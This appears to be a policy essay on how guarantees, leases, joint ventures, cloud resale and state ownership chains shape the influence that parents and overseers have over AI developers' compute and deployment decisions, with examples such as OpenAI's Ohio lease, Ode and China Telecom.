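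In July 2026, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt site that SoftBank was developing in southern Ohio for OpenAI, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. The project could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. Nvidia's shares fell 5% after news of the talks. In August, the companies reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion to address investors' concerns, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, put the guarantee's limit at $105 billion.

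OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy. Nvidia guarantees part of the value of the data centres only once they are finished, starting with the first 5 gigawatts. It does not guarantee OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would pay any shortfall in the site's value, up to the guarantee's limit.

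In return, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the site and agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia has also discussed financing OpenAI's purchase of the chips.

| | Hyperion | El Paso | SpaceX's lease from Apollo | OpenAI's Ohio site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Company managed by Apollo | SB Energy |
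| Tenant | Meta | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Lease | 4 years, renewable up to 20 | 4 years, renewable up to 20 | About 5 years for each batch | 20 years |
| Who covers a fall in value | Meta, up to about $28 billion at first | Meta, up to about $13 billion at first | SpaceX, by repaying the full cost | Nvidia, up to $105 billion |

A parent that guarantees its unit's leases can still influence the unit's plans by refusing the next guarantee. SpaceX has this power over its AI division. The OpenAI Foundation does not have this power over the Ohio site, because Nvidia provides the guarantee. Nvidia earns more when OpenAI buys more chips, so it has little reason to ask OpenAI to slow down.

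Shareholders' concerns led Nvidia to offer a smaller guarantee, which did more to limit the financing than the Foundation's listed powers could have done. But the smaller guarantee limited only Nvidia's risk, and OpenAI still signed a deal for the full 10 gigawatts.

### What it costs to leave a site

An example with invented figures shows how a guarantee affects a tenant that wants to slow down. Suppose Lab rents a data centre for $3 billion a year from a special purpose company that still owes its lenders $18 billion. Without Lab as a tenant, the site would sell for $10 billion. Lab has guaranteed the difference between the debt and the sale price, up to $16 billion. Its lease is about to expire, and it can renew for four more years.

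If Lab leaves, the lenders receive $10 billion from the sale and Lab must pay them the other $8 billion at once. Lab's payment is within the $16 billion limit and equals two years and eight months of rent. If Lab stays, it pays $3 billion a year, or $12 billion over four years. A laboratory with $5 billion in cash could therefore pay another year's rent but not the $8 billion needed to leave.

Staying also reduces the debt. Suppose that $4 billion of the $12 billion in rent covers interest and $8 billion repays the lenders, leaving a debt of $10 billion. If the site still sells for $10 billion, Lab can then leave without paying anything under the guarantee. Lab therefore pays $8 billion if it leaves now, or $12 billion over four years if it stays. Leaving now saves $4 billion if Lab has no use for the site, but staying is cheaper if the site can earn more than $1 billion a year after other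 costs. This gives Lab a financial reason to keep the site and find work for it, even if its parent wants it to use less compute.

The cost of leaving also depends on how much other companies want the site:

| Sale price without Lab | Shortfall on the debt | Lab pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | None | None | None |
| $10 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | None |
| $4 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion | None |
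| $1 billion | $17 billion | $16 billion | $1 billion |

If Lab is the only developer that slows down, a competitor may take over the site at a good price. Lab would then owe little on its guarantee, but the competitor would get the compute, which defeats the purpose if Lab's parent wanted to slow AI development as a whole. If the whole industry slows down, few companies will want the site, and Lab may have to pay most of the guarantee. A parent worried about safety can therefore expect an industry-wide pause to cost its own unit more than pausing alone, at least on its leases.

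### What a parent has to approve before signing

A parent has the most influence before its unit signs the lease, as with any compute commitment. Directors it appoints later may persuade the landlord to accept less rent or an early exit, but loan agreements commonly require lenders to approve such changes. If the tenant stops paying, the landlord can usually claim damages and rent the site to someone else, and the lenders may take over the special purpose company if it cannot repay them.

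Landlords and lenders normally have no right to make a tenant train or release a model. A parent that can direct its unit can therefore halt a training run and leave the computers idle, as long as the unit keeps paying the rent. Paying the rent is hardest for a unit that relies on sales of its models, because a parent that withdraws a model may have no money of its own to replace the lost income.

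A deal structured like Hyperion could avoid a poorly drafted veto. If a laboratory with a parent organisation had signed the same deal as Meta, a veto over borrowing might not have applied, because the laboratory would not have been the borrower. A rule that covered only controlled subsidiaries would not have applied to the venture, in which the laboratory would have held 20%. A spending limit would have covered the $5.4 billion contribution, and perhaps the $12.31 billion of initial rent, but not the possible payment under the guarantee. Each property has its own lease, so a limit on single contracts might not have covered some of them.

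A better rule would require the parent's approval for leases, guarantees and minority stakes, and would add up everything the unit could lose on a project. For Hyperion that total is $45.99 billion, which Meta already calculates for its accounts. The OpenAI Foundation's published powers include no such rule, although the Ohio lease runs for 20 years.

Before its unit signs, the parent can also negotiate an easier exit. It might ask for a lower guarantee, a right to sublet the site or a right to refuse later batches of chips. Each of these terms would shift risk to the landlord or the lenders, who will probably want a higher rent or interest rate in return.

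### Do short leases preserve an exit?

The case for these vehicles is that they spread risk and give the tenant more freedom than ownership would. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the Hyperion partnership combined Meta's skill in building data centres with Blue Owl's strength in infrastructure investment. Meta also says four-year leases give it long-term flexibility.

If Lab had borrowed $18 billion to own the site itself, it would also lose $8 billion by selling it for $10 billion. If the site became worthless, an owner would still owe $18 billion, whereas the guarantee limits Lab's payment to $16 billion. A long lease could be much worse for Lab. With 15 years left at $3 billion a year, it would still owe $45 billion in rent, though a new tenant might cover part of that. A parent that expects to change its mind should therefore prefer a short lease with a capped guarantee to a 20-year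 lease.

Meta agreed to the Hyperion deal in 2025 but cannot decline to renew its leases until 2033. It may owe money under the guarantee until about 2045.

The vehicles also spread less risk than the ownership shares suggest. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of Hyperion, but Meta's guarantee covers much of the possible fall in the campus's value. A guarantee from a company as financially strong as Meta gives lenders less reason to ask whether anyone will need the campus. Jensen expected outside investors to scrutinise managers' plans, but here they may look mainly at whether the guarantor can pay.

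A short lease without such a guarantee lets the tenant exit but leaves the landlord with the long-term cost. Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX is an example. Musk said it was a 180-day lease, with the 90-day cancellation terms applying after that, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX will have no similar exit from its own five-year chip leases unless Apollo's company has agreed to one.

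## Joint ventures and partners that deploy the models

Laboratories also use outside money to deploy their models. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a company, financed mostly by investment firms, that sends engineers into businesses to build software around the laboratory's models. Both laboratories also sell their models through cloud companies, which have their own contracts with customers. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust oversee these deployments less directly than the laboratories' own, because they depend on whatever control the laboratory has kept.

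### Two ventures with different owners

OpenAI's Deployment Company began with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, led by the investment firm TPG. OpenAI (2026) describes it as "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI". Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) put its value at $10 billion before the new investment. If OpenAI owned the whole company until then, the new investors hold at most about 29% of it.

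OpenAI therefore probably doesn't need extra votes to control the company yet. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, but Reuters could not confirm this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. These shares would matter mainly if the venture sold much more equity. OpenAI reportedly contributed $500 million at the start, at most about an eighth of the money, with an option to contribute up to $1.5 billion more.

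Anthropic's venture, Ode, is smaller. News Ghana's *Anthropic and OpenAI Launch Rival US$1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Ventures* reports that Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each committed $300 million of the $1.5 billion total. If stakes match contributions, Anthropic owns 20% and no partner has a majority. The founders' joint announcement, GIC's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs* (2026), calls the company a "standalone entity".

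Anthropic is therefore probably not Ode's parent. It might still count as controlling Ode under some legal tests, because it is also Ode's most important supplier.

Neither laboratory said at launch who appoints its venture's board. OpenAI can presumably choose most of the Deployment Company's directors, unless it promised many seats to investors. Ode's three founding partners probably share the appointments, in which case Anthropic would need at least one other partner's support to replace the chief executive.

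### Who employs the engineers

Both ventures got most of their staff by acquiring small consultancies. The Deployment Company started with Tomoro, whose roughly 150 engineers had worked for the retailer Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. In July it announced its second purchase, Northslope (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). It then had several hundred engineers, and OpenAI planned to lend it some of its own, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

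Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a consultancy acquired in May 2026 whose co-founders became Ode's chief executive and technology chief, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). In August, Ode bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, and did not disclose the price (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's engineers work alongside Ode's staff and presumably remain Anthropic employees.

These engineers give the laboratories information that a seat on the board would not. An engineer who works inside a hospital group or a bank can see what data a model can access and which actions it can take without a person's approval. But the engineer is there to make the project succeed and may be reluctant to report a problem that would delay it. A laboratory that wants to learn about safety problems this way needs to let its engineers report them to someone who is not responsible for the client.

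| | Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Money at launch | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion in commitments |
| Laboratory's contribution | Reportedly $500 million, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Control | OpenAI has a majority | No majority owner if stakes match contributions |
| Engineers | From Tomoro and Northslope, with some on loan from OpenAI | From Fractional AI and Casper Studios, working with Anthropic's engineers |
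| Models | OpenAI's | Claude where possible, otherwise rivals' |
| Basis of the laboratory's rules | Ownership | Contract |

### Prices and results since launch

The ventures appear to earn their income from engineering fees, while the laboratories earn money whenever the finished software uses their models. Neither laboratory has disclosed how it shares revenue with its venture. A laboratory could profit from a venture that only breaks even, because each project may create a customer that pays for model access for years. The outside investors receive none of that income unless their contracts give them a share, so they have more reason to want high fees.

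Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, reports that Ode works with several dozen companies. Most pay a fixed fee and own the resulting software, which they can keep using or resell without paying royalties. Fewer than 10% pay bonuses linked to results, and Ode wants to increase that share. LogicGate, which makes risk and compliance software, paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that cut its customer setup time from 120 days to 90 or less. LogicGate now sells the agent to other companies.

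Payment by results could make deployments safer or less safe. If Ode earns a bonus for cutting a process to 90 days, its engineers have a reason to remove human checks that slow it down. They also have a reason not to launch an agent that makes expensive mistakes, at least if the mistakes appear before the client pays. The second incentive would be reliable only if the contract counted errors as well as time saved.

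The Deployment Company had not disclosed prices, target industries or first customers at launch, according to WinBuzzer (2026), and it was still choosing its first clients after it bought Northslope. The most specific result in the Chinese report comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, where an OpenAI engineer helped raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80%. This result is weak evidence about the new venture because the work was part of OpenAI's own engineering programme and BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company.

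OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and became more than half of its total, its president Greg Brockman said in November. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* partly attributes this growth to the embedded engineers. Better models and new sales through cloud companies may also explain much of it, and OpenAI has published no separate figures for the venture. Barron's estimated from LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 800 such engineers in mid-November, according to the same article. Both were still short of staff. Investment firms and laboratories were working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

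### A promised return of 17.5%

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI's venture guarantees its private equity investors 17.5% a year, which Reuters could not confirm either. Axios gives the same figure as a guaranteed minimum and says the investors' profits are capped. OpenAI mentioned neither term in its announcement. If the reports are right, it matters whether OpenAI or the venture has to pay, and whether investors receive the money every year or only when they sell.

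A 17.5% annual return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the venture paid its investors nothing for five years and the return compounded, it would owe them about $9 billion, including their original $4 billion.

If the venture had to pay the $700 million each year out of its profits, charged $3 million for a typical project and kept 20% of that after paying its engineers, it would need about 1,170 projects a year. Its investment and consulting partners together sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI* describes as the venture's route to new clients. To complete that many projects, managers would have to accept clients quickly and spend little time on each. The managers could pay investors from the $4 billion for a while, but they need that money to buy consultancies and hire staff.

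The guarantee also makes a safety delay more expensive. If the Foundation's safety committee delayed a model the venture needed by six months, the investors' claim would grow by $350 million over that time while the venture earned less. The committee does not have to weigh that cost, but the venture's managers will, and so may the people at OpenAI who send information to the committee.

The investors may put less pressure on the venture than would be expected from the size of the guarantee. Their returns have a guaranteed minimum and a cap, so like lenders, they gain little from growth beyond what the venture needs to pay them. OpenAI keeps most of what the venture earns above the cap and, if it has guaranteed the return, covers any shortfall. The strongest pressure to deploy quickly is therefore likely to come from OpenAI, which is also supposed to restrain the venture.

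Clients can add to the pressure. OpenAI says the venture's engineers can build for where its most advanced models "are headed", so that clients' systems improve as new models arrive. A client that has paid for such a system will expect the next model on time. If OpenAI's managers want to stay free to delay a release, they should make sure no engineer promises a client a model that has not passed its safety review.

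### Rules by ownership and rules by contract

As the Deployment Company's majority owner, OpenAI can impose its usage and safety rules on the venture. The venture should count as one of the "controlled affiliates" that the Foundation's safety committee oversees, because OpenAI says publicly that it controls the company. But the committee's power to halt releases may not help much, because the venture mostly takes models that OpenAI has already released and connects them to clients' data and tools. The danger then depends on what the client lets the model do. For example, a model that can safely answer questions about invoices may not be safe to use for paying them. The committee would need to set rules for such projects in advance, since it could not review hundreds of them one at a time.

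Anthropic has to oversee Ode mainly through contracts. Anthropic said in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) that the venture would join the Claude Partner Network, its programme for consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. Ode must presumably follow Anthropic's terms of use whenever it uses Claude, like any other customer. But Ode uses rivals' models where it cannot use Claude, according to Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026). Anthropic's terms do not cover those models unless the partners have agreed on wider safety rules for the whole company.

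The LogicGate project shows that a deployment can end up several companies removed from the AI developer. Anthropic owns part of Ode, which built the agent. LogicGate owns the agent, and other companies now use it. Ode's board has no further say over the software once LogicGate owns it, but if the agent runs on Claude, the account holder must still follow Anthropic's terms.

Each laboratory can still use its model as a means of control:

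- **Access.** The laboratory can withdraw a model, delay a new one or limit it to approved clients. This works quickly and doesn't require a board vote at the venture. It is less effective against Ode, which can move a project to another company's model.
- **Prices.** A higher price discourages use and moves profit from the venture to the laboratory. It is a poor safety measure because it affects harmless projects as much as dangerous ones. At the Deployment Company, outside investors might also object that the majority owner was taking the venture's profits.
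- **Usage terms.** The laboratory can forbid certain uses or require human approval for some actions. It then has to find out whether clients comply.

Anthropic's name also gives it leverage over the venture. The venture's full title is Ode with Anthropic, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw permission to use its name. That would hurt the consultancy, which sells itself on its connection with Anthropic, but it would also reduce the value of Anthropic's $300 million stake, so the threat is most credible after a serious breach.

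### Microsoft's test in India

An agreement with a partner is of little use if the partner can deploy a model before anyone checks it. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

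Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model in the test. It later told the newspaper that it had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports his central claim. His statement that the board took no action afterwards has less support.

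OpenAI's directors do not seem to have known either. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that the independent directors found out about the missed review when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it there. The nonprofit's board had full legal authority over OpenAI at the time, but it had no authority over Microsoft and depended on OpenAI's managers to tell it what Microsoft was doing.

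OpenAI could have complained to Microsoft or threatened to withhold later models. But OpenAI had far more to lose from a dispute, because Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's capital and the computers it trained on. The safety board would have been stronger if Microsoft couldn't have run a model until the board approved it, for example if OpenAI had kept the weights until then.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets, and neither company appears to have published the board's decisions. The Foundation's safety committee has since gained the power to halt releases. A board of only Microsoft and OpenAI would now be too narrow anyway. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, and OpenAI has since made them available through Amazon and Google, according to The News International's *OpenAI partners with Google Cloud to sell flagship AI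 models to enterprises*.

### Resale through Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud

A business that already rents computers from Microsoft, Amazon or Google can buy access to AI models through the same account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such sales provided about $7.8 billion, or 48%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to partners that resell its models, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

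The cloud company is usually in the best position to spot misuse, because it knows who the customer is and runs the service that handles their requests. In 2025 Amazon told Bedrock's customers that the models' developers could not see their prompts. Microsoft likewise did its own misuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure. Businesses want this privacy, but it means the developer may learn about an attack only if the cloud company reports it.

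The cloud company can also close a customer's account. The laboratory can withdraw a model from the whole cloud, but every customer there would lose access because of what one did. To remove a single customer, the laboratory needs a contract that obliges the cloud company to act on its request. A ban may also fail if the customer can buy the same model elsewhere. OpenAI now sells its models directly and through three large clouds, so a customer banned by one seller could try the others, perhaps under another company's name, unless all four share information about bans.

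Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. For the first nine months of the year, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Much of this revenue may come from rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers, which harms Anthropic but is not dangerous in the way a cyberattack is. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's customers, so it can't be used to tell whether those who buy through cloud providers break the terms more often than those who buy directly.

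Laboratories control their most dangerous models more tightly by checking customers before giving them access. OpenAI announced at Amazon's re:Invent conference in late 2026 that "eligible" customers could use its GPT-6 Cyber model on Bedrock through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. This kind of check works even if nobody reads prompts later, but OpenAI would lose much of the benefit if it let a cloud company that earns a fee on every sale decide which customers are eligible.

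A laboratory would also find it costly to break with a cloud company that enforced the rules badly. For example, if Anthropic stopped selling Claude on Bedrock, it would still owe Amazon for the compute it has committed to buy. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and may favour their own models. Cloud companies have their own reasons to stop misuse, including lawsuits and attacks on their systems, so the laboratory does not always have to force them to act. The laboratory has the least influence when a large customer breaks the rules in a way that harms only the laboratory or the public.

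Under a programme that OpenAI announced at the same conference, engineers from Amazon, OpenAI and OpenAI's venture, the Deployment Company, work together on the systems of Amazon's customers. If an agent starts to do damage there, Amazon can close the account, OpenAI can withdraw the model, the Deployment Company can recall its engineers and the customer can switch the agent off. Because any of the four can act, each may wait for another to do so. The contract should therefore name one person who must stop the agent, and require the others to tell that person what they see.

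## State owners and state holding companies

A government that owns an AI developer or cloud company rarely holds the shares directly. More often, a ministry or agency owns a holding company, which owns a listed operator, which owns the subsidiary that buys the chips. The government is still the parent because it can decide who runs the holding company, but it has to work through every company in between to change a decision the subsidiary makes.

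Suppose Ministry owns all of Holding, Holding owns 60% of Operator, and Operator owns 60% of Cloud. Ministry controls Cloud through a majority at each level but has a claim to only 36% of Cloud's profits. If it presses Cloud to build a data centre that customers don't need, outside shareholders bear 64% of the loss. If Cloud paid a $1 billion dividend, and Operator and Holding passed on everything they received, Ministry would collect only $360 million.

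### The division of roles the OECD recommends

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) is the main international advice on such chains. The OECD warns that politicians may interfere in daily business until nobody is clearly responsible for the results, or pay so little attention that managers serve themselves. State ownership can also protect managers from takeover and bankruptcy, two of the threats that Jensen expected to discipline managers with too much cash.

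The OECD would divide the work as follows:

| Who | Recommended role |
|---|---|
| Government | Publishes its reasons for owning the company and any public aims the company must serve |
| Ownership agency | Votes the shares, nominates directors, and sets targets for returns, borrowing and risk |
| Board | Guides strategy, supervises managers, and appoints and removes the chief executive |
| Regulator | Makes and enforces market rules separately from the owner |

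The OECD prefers one agency to hold all the state's shares, so that companies do not receive conflicting orders from several ministries. In a corporate group, the agency deals with the parent company, which exercises the owner's rights over its subsidiaries. A state holding company can limit ministers' involvement in daily business, but the OECD cautions that this fails if politicians can interfere with the holding company itself.

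The state also learns less about a company when it owns that company through other companies. The agency should normally talk to a company through the chair of its board, and should receive no more information than its shares entitle it to. If Cloud signs a ten-year lease, the agency may hear of it only after the news has passed from Cloud to Operator, from Operator to Holding, and from Holding to the agency. If managers pass on 80% of serious problems at each of those three steps, the agency hears about 51% of them.

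An agency can reduce this problem without managing Cloud itself. The OECD's guidelines let it set expectations about risk and borrowing, so it could limit the whole group's compute commitments and require a report on any larger contract. It could also ask for test results before a subsidiary releases a powerful model. Such expectations are weaker than reserved powers, since a company that ignores them can still sign the contract. The guidelines are not binding either, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not OECD members.

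### SASAC and China Telecom

China's central government supervises about 100 large non-financial groups through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which it created in 2003. One of them, China Telecom Group, owns about 64% of China Telecom Corporation, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The listed company controls Tianyi Cloud, which rents out computing capacity, and an AI subsidiary that develops the TeleChat models. Its cloud revenue was 113.9 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in 2024.

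SASAC has only part of an owner's authority over this group. The Communist Party's personnel department chooses the top leaders of the most important central firms, including the telecom groups, so SASAC could not dismiss China Telecom's chair on its own if it thought the company was buying too many chips. The Ministry of Finance collects the state's share of the firms' profits, and another ministry regulates the industry.

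The party has a line of authority separate from the chain of shareholdings. Each large state group has a party committee that discusses major decisions before the board votes, and party committees in the subsidiaries answer to those above them. Instructions and warnings can therefore pass between a ministry and a cloud subsidiary without going through three boards. Outsiders can see little of this, so it is hard to tell how well it works for technical matters such as model safety.

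In February 2024 SASAC told the central firms to develop AI faster and build more computing centres. An AI subsidiary that wants more chips can therefore expect support from its state owner, at least if the purchase fits national plans. An official who wanted to slow the subsidiary down would have to argue against SASAC's policy.

### What central firms pay and what they keep

State firms have to give part of their profit to the government each year, unlike a Delaware subsidiary, whose directors decide on dividends. Wang (2026), in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt*, gives the current rates for firms that the central government owns outright:

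| Type of firm | Pays to the state | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, petrochemicals, power, telecoms and coal | 35% | 65% |
| Competitive industries such as electronics, transport and construction | 30% | 70% |
| Defence firms, former government research institutes, the post office and the railways | 20% | 80% |
| State policy banks, and small firms with under 100,000 yuan of payable profit | Nothing | 100% |

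Under the 2014 rates, only the tobacco monopoly paid 25%, and resource firms such as oil and power companies paid 20%. The government raised the rates during 2025. Telecom firms paid 37.8 billion yuan that year, 78% more than in 2024. If they paid the full new rate on all their payable profit, that profit was about 108 billion yuan, and they kept about 70 billion. If they paid 20% in 2024, their payable profit that year was almost the same, about 106 billion yuan. So nearly all of the increase came from the higher rate.

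The new rates reduce the money available to the group's head office more than the money available to its AI subsidiary. Suppose a state group owns 60% of a listed operator that earns 10 billion yuan and pays out 7 billion, of which the group receives 4.2 billion. If the group owes the state 35% of its 6 billion share of the profit, it pays 2.1 billion and has 2.1 billion left. At 20%, it would have paid 1.2 billion and had 3 billion left. In both cases the operator keeps 3 billion yuan, so its AI subsidiary can ask for as much as before.

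The group could recover the missing 900 million yuan through a larger dividend from the operator, but the operator would have to pay out 1.5 billion, because 40% would go to other shareholders. China Telecom's listed company promised in 2024 to raise its dividend to at least 75% of profit within three years, so it will retain at most a quarter. It can still invest more than that, because much of a telecom company's reported cost is depreciation on old equipment, which uses no cash.

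Luo Zhiheng, an economist at Yuekai Securities, told Wang that weak tax revenue was the most immediate reason the government raised the rates. He also expected the government to put the money into priorities such as technology, instead of leaving it scattered among firms. This resembles the winner-picking that Stein describes inside private groups.

Most of the money China's central government collects from state capital does not return to state firms. The Ministry of Finance's annual budget report to the legislature, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026), forecasts that the central government will collect 371.6 billion yuan from state capital in 2026. The government plans to move 250 billion yuan into the general budget, which pays for services such as health and education, and to spend 147.6 billion through the state capital budget. The increase in that spending over 2025 will mainly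 put new capital into central firms. The state can therefore return at most about 40% of what it collects, and it can choose which firms receive it.

Annual figures are easier to interpret than part-year ones. Caixin's *China’s State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026) reports that central revenue rose by 84.8% in the first seven months of 2026, to 122 billion yuan, although the ministry had forecast a fall of 4.8% for the whole year. Timing probably explains the difference, since firms would have paid little extra by July 2025 if the higher rates took effect later that year.

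### Firms that expect a rescue

A state firm's retained earnings limit its spending only if nobody will rescue it when the money runs out. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint, an idea he developed in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). He had seen Hungarian state firms lose money year after year without closing. The government gave them subsidies, reduced their taxes, let them charge higher prices or had banks lend them more. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm that spends more than it can earn or borrow on ordinary terms eventually fails.

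Kornai was most interested in how firms behave before they need help. Managers who expect somebody else to pay if a plan fails worry less about prices and ask for more equipment and investment. A profitable firm can have a soft budget constraint too, if its managers and lenders believe the state would step in after a bad year.

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a sensible owner may find it hard to refuse more money to a project that has gone over budget. Suppose a state firm starts a data centre that should cost $10 billion. After spending that, it needs another $6 billion to finish, and the completed site will be worth only $9 billion. The first $10 billion is gone, so the state loses $10 billion if it stops and $7 billion if it pays to finish. It therefore pays. Managers who foresee this have less reason to check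 the cost before they start.

The state could avoid the problem by committing to refuse a rescue, but few people would believe a promise that would cost it $3 billion to keep. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, spreading loans among many small lenders helps, because none of them can easily finance the rescue alone. A cloud subsidiary that borrows from one large state bank should therefore expect more help than one that sells bonds to many investors, unless those investors also expect the state to rescue it.

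Evidence from China fits this account. *Internal Finance and Growth* (Guariglia, Liu and Song, 2011) studied 79,841 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2007 and tested whether a firm's assets grew faster when it had more cash flow, after allowing for other influences on growth. Growth depended on cash flow in private firms but not in state firms, which suggests that state firms could borrow or obtain other support when their profits were low.

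Another possible explanation for the result is that a state firm with few good projects might not invest more even when it had the cash. The study's data also predate 2008, when China began to test its present system of collecting profits, and come from long before any of these firms bought chips for large AI models. If its finding still holds, though, a higher payment to the state will reduce investment by less than the extra amount paid, because firms can borrow more instead. Chinese state firms already had liabilities equal to 65.1% of their assets at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's SOEs register 0.5 pct revenue growth in 2025* (2026).

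A parent's current share of a unit's funding can be a poor guide to its influence when the unit expects a rescue. A parent that provides nothing today may still influence a unit that knows it will need help later and expects the parent to attach conditions. But if the unit is sure the parent will pay whatever happens, the parent bears the cost of funding it without gaining influence over it.

### Golden shares in private platforms

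The Chinese state also has rights in companies that it did not build and does not finance. It can get them through golden shares, which are small or nominal holdings with special rights attached. In April 2021 a company belonging to three state bodies paid about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a Chinese subsidiary of the group that owns TikTok. One of the three bodies was a fund connected with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The buyer got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, an official with experience in internet regulation.

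The OECD says that whether a golden share amounts to control depends on the powers it carries. The official on the board of ByteDance's subsidiary is one of three directors and cannot outvote the other two, so his seat alone would probably not make the subsidiary a state enterprise. The seat does let him see board papers and object before the board decides. The other directors also know that his colleagues at the regulator can suspend the company's apps, which gives his objections more weight than his single vote.

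These rights apply only to the company that issued the share. The Beijing subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video services, and ByteDance said the state's stake had no bearing on its business outside China. The group also develops AI models and buys large numbers of chips, but the official on the Beijing board has no formal vote on any chip contracts that other subsidiaries sign. To approve compute commitments, a government would need a golden share in the company that signs them or in the group's parent.

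### Humain, MGX and G42

In the Gulf, the chain from government to AI company is much shorter. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's main sovereign wealth fund, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the state investor Mubadala and the technology group G42 founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. The people who chaired these organisations in 2025 came from two ruling families:

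| Organisation | Owners or founders | Chair in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman |
| Humain | PIF | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman |
| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed |
| G42 | Investors including Mubadala and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed |
| MGX | Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed |

Mohammed bin Salman is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser, and he and Sheikh Mansour are brothers of its president.

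The crown prince chairs both PIF and its subsidiary Humain, so he can stop a Humain project without first persuading a holding company's board. But nobody at PIF is well placed to overrule him if he backs a bad investment. The OECD advises against putting politicians on a state firm's board if they can materially influence the conditions it operates in, and it recommends an independent chair. A ruler who wants to build an industry quickly may think that following this advice would delay him, but it would also give the government a second opinion on contracts worth billions of dollars.

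PIF is Humain's main source of capital, so it has the power to withhold money. PIF's income comes partly from dividends paid by Aramco, the state oil company. A fall in the oil price could therefore cut Humain's budget even if its customers were buying more compute.

MGX relies more on partners. It joined Microsoft, the investment firm BlackRock and others in a venture that aims to raise $30 billion of equity and, with borrowing, invest up to $100 billion in data centres and power. In October 2025 members of the venture agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for about $40 billion. This way, Abu Dhabi can take part in much larger projects than it would finance alone, but it has to share decisions with investors who want a commercial return.

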